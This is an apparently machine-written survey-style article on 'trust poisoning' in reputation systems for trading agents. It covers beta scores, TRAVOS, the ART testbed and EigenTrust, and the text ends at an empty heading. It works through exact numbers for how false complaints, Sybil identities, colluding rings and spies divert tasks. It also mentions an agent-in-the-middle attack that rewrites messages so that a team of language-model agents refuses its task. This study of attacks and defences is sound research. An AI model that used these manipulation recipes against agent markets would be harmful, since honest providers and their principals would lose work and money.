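# Trust poisoning in networks of trading agents: how false reputation messages change which agents are trusted

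## How agents use reputation and what a false report does

A software agent that trades for a person or a firm (its principal) often has to choose a partner it has never dealt with. For example, a dozen agents may offer to do a translation it needs. Some do good work, some do poor work, and a few take the money and deliver nothing, but their offers look much the same. The buyer therefore turns to reputation: the ratings, recommendations, complaints and claims of skill that circulate among agents. Trust poisoning is the manipulation of those messages. The attacker changes only what the buyer reads about a provider, without tampering with either agent's software. If the attack works, the buyer sends its tasks and money to the wrong provider even though it follows its own rules correctly.

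Courts are a poor substitute for reputation in online trade. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) pointed out in *The Beta Reputation System* that online traders often don't know which jurisdiction covers a contract, and that legal action can cost more than the contract is worth. A shared record of past conduct gives providers another reason to behave well, because cheating loses them future customers.

A buyer's best evidence about a provider is its own experience. An agent that has used a provider thirty times hardly needs anyone else's opinion, and an attacker can't easily fake those dealings. But direct evidence is scarce. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) describes systems that agents constantly join and leave, so buyers keep meeting strangers with no history (the "cold start" problem). Buyers must then rely on witness reports, which are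 third parties' accounts of their own dealings, and most trust poisoning enters through these reports.

Lygizou and Kalles propose doing without witness reports. Instead, each provider keeps its own record and judges whether it is fit for a task. This removes false recommendations, but it leaves the judgement to the party with the most to gain from overrating itself. Their simulations assume that agents are honest and willing.

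*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reputation, an agent's public, verifiable history, from trust, the private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular task. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives the example "I trust you despite your bad reputation", which someone with good first-hand experience could reasonably say. A buyer may also believe that a provider succeeds nine times in ten and still refuse to depend on it, because a failure would be ruinous. An attacker falsifies the public record to change the private decision, and how much the decision changes depends on how the delegator gets from the record to the decision.

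### From reports to a score

Many systems boil the reports down to one number. A simple and much-used version is the beta score of Jøsang and Ismail. If r counts the good reports about an agent and s the bad ones, the score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

An agent with no reports scores 1/2, which is neutral. An agent with seven good reports and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. The formula adds 1 to the number of good reports and 2 to the total because it starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The score is the expected success rate given the reports. This keeps scores based on only a few reports away from the extremes. A single good report, for example, raises a newcomer's score only to 0.667.

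The system pools reports from several witnesses by adding up their r's and s's, in any order. Jøsang and Ismail assume that the reports are independent, so that no report counts twice. An attacker who files five complaints under five names violates this assumption without breaking any rule the system can check. Their scheme also lets a report carry more weight than 1, for instance when the transaction was large, so without a cap, one complaint could count as much as five. They also discount reports from witnesses with poor reputations and use a forgetting factor to reduce the weight of old reports.

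All of this assumes that the witness could tell a good outcome from a bad one. *MiniRep* (2026) points to a setting where that assumption fails. When several language-model agents debate a question and only their joint answer is visible, nobody observes what each agent contributed, and a wrong answer can look reasonable.

### From a score to a choice

The buyer still needs a rule for turning scores into a decision, and there are three common ones.

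An agent can choose the candidate with the highest reputation score. If the scores are honest, this gives the best expected result on the next task, but it concentrates the work. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, simulated a file-sharing network of 20 honest peers under this rule, and one peer was on its way to serving virtually every request it could answer. The dominant peer differed between runs, which suggests that chance early in each run determined which one it was.

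An agent can choose a partner at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to its reputation score. Kamvar and colleagues also tested this rule, reserving a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero so that newcomers could get started. The busiest peer then served 8% of requests, and in their measurements the rule kept out bad files as well as always choosing the highest-scoring peer did.

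An agent can also accept any candidate whose score is above a threshold, then choose among those on price or speed. Tomašev and colleagues describe using scores as this kind of filter. They would also let scores determine how much freedom an agent gets once it has the job, with caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight for low-trust agents. They also propose that a sudden drop in reputation should automatically cancel an agent's active permissions. This is sensible when an agent has started behaving badly, but it would also seem to let anyone who can produce a burst of false complaints stop an honest agent in the middle of a task.

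### Five false complaints

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two agents. Agent A has 18 good reports and 2 bad ones, and agent B has 9 good and 3 bad, all honest. Then an attacker starts filing false complaints about A.

| False complaints about A | A's score | B's score | Take-the-best picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.864 | 0.714 | A |
| 1 | 0.826 | 0.714 | A |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.714 | A |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.714 | A |
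| 4 | 0.731 | 0.714 | A |
| 5 | 0.704 | 0.714 | B |

The first four complaints lower A's score considerably, but A loses no tasks because its score is still higher than B's. The fifth puts A's score below B's, and every new task then goes to B for as long as the scores stay in that order.

Suppose A's true success rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.7. A buyer that switches from A to B loses an average of 0.2 successes per task, and its failure rate triples from 10% to 30%. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, call this kind of quantity "routing regret", the gap in true competence between the best available agent and the one chosen using the scores. Routing regret measures harm better than the change in A's score does, since four complaints change the score a lot but cause no regret, because the buyer still chooses A.

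Under the proportional rule, the same five complaints have much less effect. A's share of the tasks falls from about 55% to 50%, and the buyer's expected successes per hundred tasks fall from 81 to 80. Without the complaints, take-the-best would have given the buyer 90, so randomising limits the damage from false complaints but loses nine successes per hundred tasks when there are none. Under a threshold rule, the effect depends on the threshold. At 0.70, both agents still qualify after five complaints, and the sixth excludes A by lowering its score to 0.679. At 0.75, the fourth complaint excludes A, and since B never qualified, the buyer has no agent to choose.

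Five false complaints put B only slightly ahead of A, however. If B fails its next task, its score drops to 0.667 and A leads again. An attacker who wants the diversion to last will send more than five. Ten false complaints lower A's score to 0.594, and B would have to fail its next three tasks to fall below that. A would need 14 new good reports in a row to climb back above B's 0.714, but under take-the-best it gets no tasks while B leads, so it can't earn them.

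The attacker could praise B instead, but it would take 16 false good reports to lift B past A's honest 0.864. Fewer complaints are needed here because A's record is mostly good, so each bad report lowers its score sharply. A longer record is harder to change. If A had 180 good reports and 20 bad, the attacker would need 52 complaints to do what five did above. Direct experience also gives a buyer some protection. Kamvar and colleagues suggest mixing the public score with the agent's own experience. A buyer who gives the two equal weight and has had ten good dealings with A (0.917 on its own count) would still put A at 0.81 after the five complaints. The attack most affects buyers who have never dealt with A, and they are also the ones who need reputation most.

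An attacker can do these calculations in advance. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) adopts the standard cryptographic assumption that the adversary knows the rules of the system, which is reasonable when the scoring formula is published.

### The forms of attack

Bad-mouthing, as in the example, is only one of the ways to corrupt a reputation. The main forms are these:

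| Attack | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Ballot stuffing | False praise adds good reports to an agent's record. |
| Bad-mouthing | False complaints add bad reports to a victim's record. |
| Sybil identities | One party opens many accounts and reports from each as if it were a separate witness. |
| Collusion | Several parties agree to praise one another or to complain about the same victim. |
| Whitewashing | An agent with a bad record drops its identity and returns under a new one. |
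| Alternating conduct | An agent behaves well until its score is high, cheats until it is low, and starts again. |
| Slow build-up | The attacker adds false praise a little at a time, so that no single period shows a jump. |
| Altering in transit | Someone between the witness and the buyer changes an honest report on its way. |

Authors use different names for these attacks. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009) call the first two "self-promoting" and "slandering" in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*. In *DGTEN*, Usman and Lee (2025) call ballot stuffing "good-mouthing" and the gradual version "slow-poisoning", and Tomašev and colleagues call a false failure report "reputation sabotage". The same name can also refer to different attacks. In *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), an "on-off attack" is a run of n good acts followed by m bad ones, while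 in Usman and Lee's simulation the attackers bad-mouth 10% of the well-regarded agents in one period and pause in the next. "Trust poisoning" is a convenient but unsettled term for the whole family of attacks.

For defence, it matters more who is lying, and about whom.

A false complaint about another agent can come from a genuine participant, under its own name, with a valid signature. The signature proves who sent the complaint but doesn't show that the complaint is true. The usual next step is to require proof that the complainer did business with the victim, which Hoffman and colleagues list among the main defences. This stops complaints about dealings that never happened, but it doesn't stop reputation sabotage, in which the attacker gives the victim a real task, receives real work and then reports a failure. The attacker has valid proof of the transaction, so the defence only makes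 it pay for a task before it can complain.

The system can also compare reports and discard those that disagree with the rest or with the buyer's own experience. Hoffman and colleagues think this works against small groups that send false reports. They see little hope of telling slander from deserved complaints when it comes from a larger group that behaves well towards everyone except one victim. Making the score less sensitive to complaints would reduce the harm from slander, but it would also let real cheats keep their customers for longer.

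Lies about oneself call for different remedies because they depend on identity. An agent needs extra identities, called Sybils, to praise itself, and a new identity to escape a bad record. With 2 good reports and 8 bad, an agent has a beta score of 0.25, but re-registering under a new name raises it to 0.5. Designers respond by charging for identities, tying each one to something unique in the real world, or starting newcomers with low scores. All of these measures also burden honest newcomers, and they only limit the damage. Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybilproof, a class that includes scores like those Google's PageRank gives to web pages. On one blockchain, where accounts are cheap, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged 96.3% of the feedback about registered AI agents as Sybil.

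Identity checks don't stop collusion, because the colluders are separate parties who make real deals with one another. Jøsang and Ismail recount an early case from eBay, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales. The sale fell through only because the buyer grew suspicious just before paying.

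Those honest sales are hard for any defence to handle because the reports about them were true. The same goes for alternating conduct, and for an agent that takes only easy tasks to keep its record clean. Signatures, receipts and identity checks don't help in these cases. Giving recent behaviour more weight does, either with a forgetting factor or with a "sliding window" that keeps only a fixed number of the latest reports. But it also makes bad-mouthing easier. If only the last ten reports count, five false complaints leave A with at most five good reports and a score of 0.5, compared with 0.704 on the full record. Hoffman and colleagues describe the same trade-off: in a system with no protection against false reports, reacting quickly to negative reports lets attackers drive honest participants out.

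Tampering is the only kind of poisoning that cryptography protects against directly. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) tests an "agent-in-the-middle" attack on teams of language-model agents, in which the attacker intercepts and rewrites messages to and from one agent. The tested version tries to make the team refuse its task. If the witness signs its report and the buyer checks the signature, a rewritten report fails the check. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this, along with encrypted connections.

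Signatures prevent a relay from altering A's good reports, but the relay may still withhold them. In the example, it would have to withhold 12 of the 18 before B came out ahead. The buyer would see only a shorter record, with every signature on it valid.

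## Weighing witness reports: the trading-agent models of the 2000s

Even when a report is signed, the buyer has to decide how much to believe the witness. Researchers worked on this problem in the 2000s, mostly in simulated markets where some witnesses lied. A buyer can drop reports that differ from the rest, or check each witness's past reports against what happened afterwards.

Dellarocas (2000) also tried to remove the opportunity to lie by hiding traders' identities from one another, so that a malicious buyer can't pick out a victim to bad-mouth. This is less effective against ballot stuffing, because a seller can still signal to its accomplices. He therefore proposed a statistical filter against ballot stuffing, which splits a seller's ratings into a higher and a lower group and discards the higher one.

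### Dropping reports far from the majority

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska (2004) added a filter to the beta score to remove witnesses whose reports are too favourable or too unfavourable. *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, by Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, describes how it works. Each witness's good and bad reports define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is on that witness's evidence alone. The system pools all the reports into one score, then drops any witness for whom that score is implausible, for example because it falls in the lowest or highest 1% of the witness's curve.

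In the earlier example, agent A has 18 good reports and 2 bad. If all twenty come from one honest witness and a liar files five complaints under a single name, A's pooled score falls to 0.704. Five failures and no successes are unlikely if A's success rate is above 0.54, so the filter drops the liar and A's score returns to 0.864. If the liar instead files the five complaints under five names, each name reports only one failure, which is compatible with success rates up to 0.90. The filter then keeps all five reports, and A stays at 0.704, just behind B.

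The filter fails completely when half the witnesses lie. If the honest half report only successes and the liars only failures, the pooled score is 0.5. Once every witness has filed six reports, that score is implausible given any one witness's reports, so the filter drops honest witnesses and liars alike. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a simulated market with 90 buyers and 6 sellers. When half the buyers lied, the share of honest buyers that the filter misclassified climbed towards 100% over 120 days. The filter did worse than guessing when more than half lied.

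Liars can cause this when they make up at least half of the agents reporting on one provider, even if they are less than half of the whole market. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, describe a provider that no honest witness has dealt with yet, so everyone who offers an opinion about it has a reason to lie.

The filter can discard even honest reports. Zhang and colleagues give the case of a seller with 500 good reports and no bad ones, whose score is about 0.998. If a witness has filed only one, two or three good reports, that is too little evidence to make such a high score plausible by the filter's standard, so the filter discards those reports, although they agree with everyone else's.

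### Checking a witness against what happened

In TRAVOS, a trust model that Teacy and colleagues designed for groups of agents working together under contract, a buyer judges a witness by the accuracy of its past reports. The buyer first calculates a beta score from its own dealings with the provider, then the probability that this score is within a chosen margin of the true value. If that probability is high enough, the buyer doesn't consult witnesses. Otherwise it collects their reports and adjusts each one before adding it to the total.

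The liar's report on A shows how the adjustment works. It lists no successes and five failures, which on its own implies a success rate of 1/7, or 0.143. TRAVOS divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, five in Teacy and colleagues' illustration, and this report falls in the lowest, 0 to 0.2. The buyer looks up its past jobs with providers that the same witness had given a report in that bin. Suppose there were four such jobs and three went well. If the witness's bad reports were accurate, no more than about a fifth should have.

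The buyer turns the four outcomes into a beta distribution of their own. The share of that distribution between 0 and 0.2 is the estimated probability that the witness's report is accurate, written ρ. Here ρ is only 0.007. The buyer then moves the report towards "no information", a state in which every success rate is equally likely. If E is the success rate that the report implies and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain that rate is, the adjusted values are

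E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5) and σ′ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289),

where 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of the no-information state. For the liar, E goes from 0.143 to 0.498, and σ from 0.124 to 0.288. Finally, the buyer converts the adjusted values back into counts of good and bad reports. The table gives the result for the liar, for the honest witness and for a stranger who files the same five complaints.

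| Witness | Report on A | Jobs after similar reports | ρ | Report counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 18 good, 2 bad | 9 succeeded, 1 failed | 0.678 | 5.31 good, 1.14 bad |
| Known liar | 0 good, 5 bad | 3 succeeded, 1 failed | 0.007 | 0.01 good, 0.02 bad |
| Stranger | 0 good, 5 bad | none | 0.200 | 0.18 good, 0.57 bad |

With the honest witness and the known liar, A scores 0.745. If the honest witness also supplied B's 9 good and 3 bad reports, and 7 of the 10 jobs that followed similar reports from it went well, B scores 0.616 and the buyer stays with A. The lie has almost no effect, but the honest witness also loses about two thirds of its weight.

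The adjustment also limits the effect of exaggerated reports. Teacy and colleagues use a worked example to show that, under simple pooling, a witness that claims 10,000 dealings outweighs all the others. TRAVOS reduces large counts much more than small ones, so a thousand complaints from a stranger count for about as much as one.

However, the method is weak against witnesses with no history. For them, as the stranger's row shows, ρ equals the bin width, 0.2, so a stranger's complaints carry about 35 times the weight of the known liar's. A liar who has been caught can therefore regain influence by returning under a new name, which is whitewashing by a witness instead of a seller. Four strangers with five complaints each would put A below B again.

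The buyer also has to deal with a provider to discover that a complaint about that provider was false. If the buyer believes the complaint and goes elsewhere, it sees no outcome that would lower its trust in the liar. False praise is easier to detect because it leads the buyer to deal with the bad provider.

Teacy and colleagues tested the model with 20 witnesses and 101 providers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The liars reported the reverse of what they had seen, so a provider that succeeded 90% of the time came out at 10%. In populations containing liars, TRAVOS estimated the providers' success rates at least as accurately as the majority filter, and it improved as the buyer gained experience of the witnesses, while the filter stayed where it was. When all 20 witnesses lied, both did worse than a buyer who assumed 0.5 for every provider, though TRAVOS did less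 badly. (A witness that reliably reports the opposite of the truth is actually very informative, but TRAVOS only learns to ignore it.)

When half the witnesses lied and the buyer had ten past dealings to judge each of them by, using the reports could temporarily make its estimates worse than relying on direct evidence alone. With twenty dealings, this did not happen. Ten were too few because the dealings were spread over five bins, which left only about two in each.

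Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in their market. With 30% of buyers lying, the majority filter was much better than TRAVOS at spotting them for the first ten days, because the filter needs no personal history. After about thirty days, TRAVOS was better. When they had sellers behave honestly and then start cheating, TRAVOS fell almost to the level of guessing, because a witness who truthfully praised such a seller before the change looks like a liar afterwards.

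Their own model combines the buyer's private experience of a witness with how well the witness agrees with everyone else, and it relies on that agreement only while the buyer has little private experience. It did best overall in their tests, though this is weaker evidence than the same result from an outside group would be. Its performance dipped when 40% of buyers lied, because it was still giving weight to a public opinion that the liars had distorted.

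### A contest between appraisers

Groups that test their own models in their own simulations can't easily compare results. *A Demonstration of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed*, by Fullam, Klos and colleagues (2005), presented a common game for testing them. Each agent is a painting appraiser that knows some artistic eras better than others. When a client brings a painting from an unfamiliar era, the appraiser can buy opinions from its rivals, as well as information about how reliable those rivals are. The rivals may lie in both kinds of sale. Accurate appraisals bring an agent more clients, and the agent with the most money at the end wins.

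Lecture slides by Sukthankar list the prices as $100 for appraising a client's painting, $10 for an opinion and $1 for answering a question about reputation. Since the appraisers compete for a fixed number of clients, one that sells a good opinion for $10 may help a rival take $100 jobs from it, which gives appraisers a reason to lie.

A team that included the developers of TRAVOS won the 2006 competition against 16 other entries, finishing about 28% ahead of the runner-up in the final. As Teacy, Huynh and colleagues describe in *The ART of IAM*, the winning agent compared rivals' opinions with the paintings' true values to estimate how large each rival's errors tended to be, and gave more weight to the opinions of rivals with smaller errors. To guard against liars, it discarded a rival's opinions if even the worst honest appraiser would have been very unlikely to make errors as large as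 the rival's recent ones.

This test is lenient because, by the team's calculation, an honest appraiser's errors could have a standard deviation of one and a half times the painting's value. A rival that always doubled the true price would therefore never fail. The agent would still have given that rival less weight, because it also estimated each rival's error. The 28% margin doesn't show how much the lie detection contributed, because the competition scored the whole strategy, including how much the agent spent on opinions and how it allocated its own effort.

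### Cheating when every witness is honest

All these defences focus on the witnesses. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, asked what a dishonest seller could do if every witness told the truth. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 honest, 250 that cheated at random half the time, and 250 that followed a planned attack. A buyer paid in advance and found out 14 days later whether the seller had cheated it. Each simulation ran for 1,000 days, and the results come from the last 500, after buyers had time to learn.

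Kerr and Cohen tested TRAVOS and four other models. Tran and Cohen's model uses only direct evidence. The beta system pools everyone's experience, and they ran it without a filter because all the reports were honest. In Yu and Singh's model, buyers ask their neighbours when they don't have enough evidence of their own. In Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design, a seller puts up "trust units" in proportion to the value of each sale and loses them if it cheats.

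The table gives an attacker's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's. Above 100, cheating pays better than honesty.

| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Proliferation | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Reputation lag | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Re-entry | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
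| Value imbalance | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Combined attacks | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

The models are usually tested against random cheating, which four of the five withstood. The planned attacks were far more successful. In one, called proliferation, a seller offers the same product through many accounts. If a buyer can't tell ten offers apart and nine come from one seller, that seller gets the sale nine times in ten, so it can take most of the market while delivering every order honestly.

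A seller using reputation lag behaves well for 45 days, cheats for 15 while its reputation does not yet reflect the cheating, and then opens new accounts. In a re-entry attack, the seller skips the honest phase, advertises everything, delivers nothing, and replaces its accounts when their reputations collapse. Flooding the market with offers also makes buyers less likely to try an honest seller and learn to rely on it. In a value-imbalance attack, the seller is honest in small sales and cheats in large ones, which works when a $5 sale and a $500 sale count equally toward its reputation.

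TRAVOS did worse than the unfiltered beta system against every planned attack in the table. Kerr and Cohen give two reasons. First, TRAVOS discounts a witness's reports until the witness has proved reliable, so it learns more slowly when witnesses are honest. Second, once a buyer has enough experience of a seller, it stops asking witnesses and misses their warnings when the seller starts cheating.

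In the combined attack, the attackers ran every tactic except proliferation in parallel on separate accounts and profited from those that worked, so they didn't need to know which trust model they faced. Kerr and Cohen chose the settings by guesswork and reported one run for each result, though they found little variation between runs. Two thirds of the sellers in their market were dishonest, and opening an account cost nothing. If accounts were expensive to open, re-entry and proliferation would become much less effective, but value imbalance and alternating conduct would not. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that an agent can exploit several kinds of trust model indefinitely by alternating its conduct in a suitable cycle. These include the probabilistic family to which TRAVOS belongs.

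### A reputation system that helped the scammers

Weighting ratings by the money involved is an obvious way to address value imbalance, and it also seems to make false praise expensive. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*, simulated a market with this rule, in which 1,000 agents, a tenth of them suppliers, traded every day for six months. A fifth of the agents were scammers, organized in rings averaging about eight members, who bought from one another and rated one another highly. Honest buyers gave every scammer a zero.

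Scammers made ten times as many transactions a day as honest agents, but their transactions were smaller. An honest agent's average purchase was 100 times as large as a scammer's in the "healthy" market, 20 times in the "semi-healthy" market and 10 times in the "unhealthy" market. The smaller the scammers' purchases were, the less weight their praise carried. The main measure was the share of honest buyers' spending that went to scammers.

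In the healthy market, that share was 0.06% without the reputation system and 0.04% with it, at the settings that Kolonin and colleagues preferred. In the unhealthy market, it was also 0.06% without the system. Five of the nine settings tested left it almost unchanged, at 0.07% or 0.08%, and the other four raised it to at least 0.48%. In the worst case it reached 1.32%, so buyers lost about 22 times as much as they did without the system, and the scammers' earnings rose from 2.2% of what they spent to 37.1%.

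Kolonin and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the design suggests a cause. Without reputation scores, buyers try new suppliers at random and drop those that disappoint them, so a scammer finds new victims only by chance. With scores, buyers look for suppliers with good reputations, which the rings manufacture by buying from their own members. These purchases cost little because the money stays inside the ring.

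The scoring rule also gives complaints very little influence. The published algorithm multiplies each rating by the payment, then adds up the results to get a supplier's new score. A cheated buyer's rating of zero therefore adds nothing to the scammer's total, whatever the payment, but it doesn't cancel any of the ring's praise either. Kolonin and colleagues tried turning the lowest ratings into negative numbers and found that this made the results worse overall.

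The damage depended on how fast scores changed. Three of the four bad settings kept only 10% of the previous score at each daily update, so a day of heavy trading inside a ring could quickly raise its members' scores. When the system kept 90%, losses stayed at 0.07% or 0.08%. Weekly updates also helped. In an unhealthy market with weekly surges in purchasing, buyers lost 0.36% to scams with daily updates, 0.05% with weekly updates, and 0.07% with no system.

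Losses also depended on how buyers chose among suppliers. In a separate set of runs on the unhealthy market, where buyers without scores lost 0.04%, choosing in proportion to reputation raised the loss to 0.06% and always choosing the top supplier raised it to 0.09%. Choosing at random among all suppliers above a threshold raised it to 1.05%, because a ring only has to get its members over the threshold for each to be as likely to be chosen as the best honest supplier.

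The system still benefited buyers slightly. In the first set of runs on the unhealthy market, their average rating of their purchases went from 0.55 to between 0.55 and 0.58, probably because the scores also helped them find the better honest suppliers. An operator who watched only customer satisfaction could miss the rise in fraud.

### Credibility scores for language-model agents

Researchers have since applied the idea behind TRAVOS to teams of language models that answer questions together. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) score each agent's credibility by its contributions to earlier answers, and use the scores to weight the agents' later contributions. In their experiments, this reduced the influence of adversarial agents even when most agents were adversarial, a case in which majority filtering fails. Dynamic reputation filtering (DRF), also from 2025, has agents rate one another's work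 and turns the ratings into a reputation for honesty and ability. It then favours agents with high scores when choosing among them, but still gives rarely used agents a chance. In its developers' tests on logical reasoning and code generation, DRF produced better results and more efficient teamwork.

The majority can also be wrong without any attacker. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, observes that language-model agents with similar training data and prompts tend to make the same mistakes on the same inputs. When most of a team is confidently wrong in this way, a filter that drops unusual reports would drop the correct ones.

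Mittal proposes that agents judge attesters much as TRAVOS judges witnesses. Attesters are outside parties that test an agent and vouch for its ability. The calling agent compares an attester's predictions with the results it gets, and discounts attesters that regularly promise too much. Mittal argues for this design but does not test it. The design requires the caller to recognise a bad result, which is hard when a wrong answer is fluent and well organised. Mittal also accepts that a provider and an attester can profit from colluding until the caller has seen enough results of its own.

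## EigenTrust: passing trust along a network

With TRAVOS, a buyer knows almost nothing about witnesses it has never used. EigenTrust lets the buyer draw on other agents' opinions of those witnesses. Kamvar and colleagues designed it in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where some peers (members of the network) answered requests with fake or damaged files. They reasoned that peers who provide good files are also likely to report honestly on others, so each peer's reports should be weighted in proportion to its own reputation.

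Each agent i subtracts its bad dealings with agent j from its good ones to get s_ij. It then replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0).

An agent with net results of 6 for A, 3 for B and −2 for C gives A two thirds of its trust, B one third and C nothing. The shares each agent gives add up to 1, so an attacker gains nothing by reporting a million good dealings with an accomplice instead of ten.

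An agent's score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the score of the agent that gives it. Since every score depends on other scores, the system starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. With 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds. Kamvar and colleagues also send part of the trust back to a few agents chosen in advance, which gives the full formula:

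t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

- t is the list of all agents' scores, which add up to 1.
- C is the table of shares, with c_ij in row i and column j. Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so that Cᵀt adds up what each agent receives.
- p lists the shares of the pre-trusted agents, such as the network's designers and first users. With three of them, each has 1/3 and everyone else has 0.
- a is a number between 0 and 1, the share of all trust that returns to the pre-trusted agents at each step.

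EigenTrust treats an agent that trusts nobody as trusting the pre-trusted agents. An agent's score is also the long-run fraction of time that a random walker spends at that agent. At each step, the walker follows one of the current agent's ratings with probability 1 − a, choosing among them in proportion to the shares, and otherwise jumps to a pre-trusted agent. PageRank scores web pages in much the same way.

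Bad-mouthing by strangers has no effect under this rule. The five false complaints that put agent A behind B in the earlier example would not hurt A if they came from agents that had never trusted it, because a negative result counts as zero and A was already getting zero from them. Honest complaints are just as weak because, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge, the shares don't distinguish a bad experience from no experience. A cheated buyer can withdraw its own trust but can't reduce anyone else's.

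### What a ring of colluders gains

False praise is a bigger problem. Suppose a group of agents rate only one another. Let m be the group's total score and q the trust that honest agents direct at it in each step. None of the group is pre-trusted. In the next step, the group keeps what it already has and receives q, both reduced by the factor 1 − a:

m = (1 − a)(m + q).

Solving for m gives

m = (1 − a)q / a.

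With a = 0.1 and q = 0.02, the ring holds 18% of all the trust in the network. This is ten times the share of a single agent that receives the same inflow and passes its trust back to honest agents, which holds (1 − a)q = 0.018, or 1.8%. In the random walk, a walker that arrives at the single agent leaves at the next step, but a walker that enters the ring stays until it jumps to a pre-trusted agent, which takes 1/a = 10 steps on average.

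The number of members doesn't appear in the formula. Two accounts that rate each other are enough, so one attacker can form a ring. If all the honest trust arrives at the first account, it scores 0.095 and the second scores 0.085. Under the proportional rule, the ring's total score determines how often buyers pick one of its members. Under take-the-best, the attacker needs one account with a high score, and adding the second account raises the first's score from 0.018 to 0.095.

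(The calculation holds q fixed. In practice, a growing ring leaves honest agents with less trust to give. If they direct a constant 2% of their trust at the ring, it levels off at 0.153.)

A larger a makes the ring less profitable. The table keeps q at 0.02.

| a | Ring's total score | Single agent's score | Minimum held by pre-trusted agents | Average ratings followed between jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
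| 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.018 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.016 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 50% | 1 |

At a = 0.5, the ring has only twice the single agent's score, but the pre-trusted agents hold at least half of all trust however they behave. The walker also follows only one rating on average before it jumps back, so an honest agent far from the pre-trusted group gets little credit for good work. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) illustrates the effect with a related score that combines a user's pre-trusted status and other users' ratings, with adjustable weights. In that paper, one pre-trusted user scored 0.53 when ratings had 90% of the weight and 0.89 when they had 20%.

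The choice of pre-trusted agents then matters a great deal. If one of three pre-trusted agents joins the ring, the ring also receives a/3 at every step, and its total becomes (1 − a)q/a + 1/3. In the example, that raises the total from 0.18 to 0.51. Increasing a doesn't reduce the extra 1/3. Kamvar and colleagues therefore recommend choosing very few pre-trusted peers, and note that these peers can stay anonymous, since in their simulations they had above-average scores but rarely the highest ones.

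### The attacks in the original simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in a simulated network of 63 good peers, 3 of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious ones. The malicious peers linked themselves to the ten best-connected peers to receive as many requests as possible. Good peers sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. Downloaders followed the proportional rule, with its 10% reserve for newcomers.

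When 40% of peers were malicious and formed a ring, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. The results were almost the same when the malicious peers acted separately. But forming a ring raised the attackers' scores considerably when there were no pre-trusted peers.

This is only weak evidence that EigenTrust resists collusion in general, because the ring's members always sent bad files. Honest peers had no reason to trust them, so q was close to zero, and a ring that receives no trust from outside ends up with none whenever a is above zero. Attacks did better when the attackers earned some trust from honest peers.

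In one attack, 20 malicious peers sent good files part of the time to 53 good peers. They did the most damage when half their files were good, at which point 28% of all downloads were bad. In another attack, the malicious peers divided the work. "Spies" sent only good files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices that sent only bad files. EigenTrust assumes that a peer with good files also gives honest ratings, which was not true of the spies. Downloaders had no reason to lower a spy's rating, since its own files were good.

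The spies and their accomplices delivered around 5,000 bad files while uploading about 500 good ones. Peers that mixed good files with bad delivered about 2,500 bad files with the same number of good uploads. Kamvar and colleagues conclude that spies would probably be an attacker's best choice. The comparison is rough, because the spy attack used 40 malicious peers and the mixed attack only 20. Without spies, 40 malicious peers also delivered almost as many bad files while uploading only about 100 good ones, so it is unclear how much the spies contributed.

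An attacker can also do damage without earning any trust, by registering thousands of accounts and discarding each one after it sends a single bad file. These accounts all have a score of zero, but they get most of the 10% of downloads reserved for newcomers, so honest newcomers rarely get a chance to prove themselves. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new account solve a puzzle that a computer can't. In a market of software agents, the puzzle would keep out honest agents too unless their principals solved it for them.

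EigenTrust also does nothing about a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred requests and good files the rest of the time. Kamvar and colleagues considered this tolerable for music and video files. An agent that handles payments could similarly steal a large sum after 99 correct transfers, and its rating would barely change.

In the distributed version, several other peers calculate each peer's score, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Kamvar and colleagues say that a ring of more than 40% of the network's peers could influence these votes. They also simulated networks in which 70% of peers were malicious, but assumed that the scores were calculated correctly.

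### Copying the network

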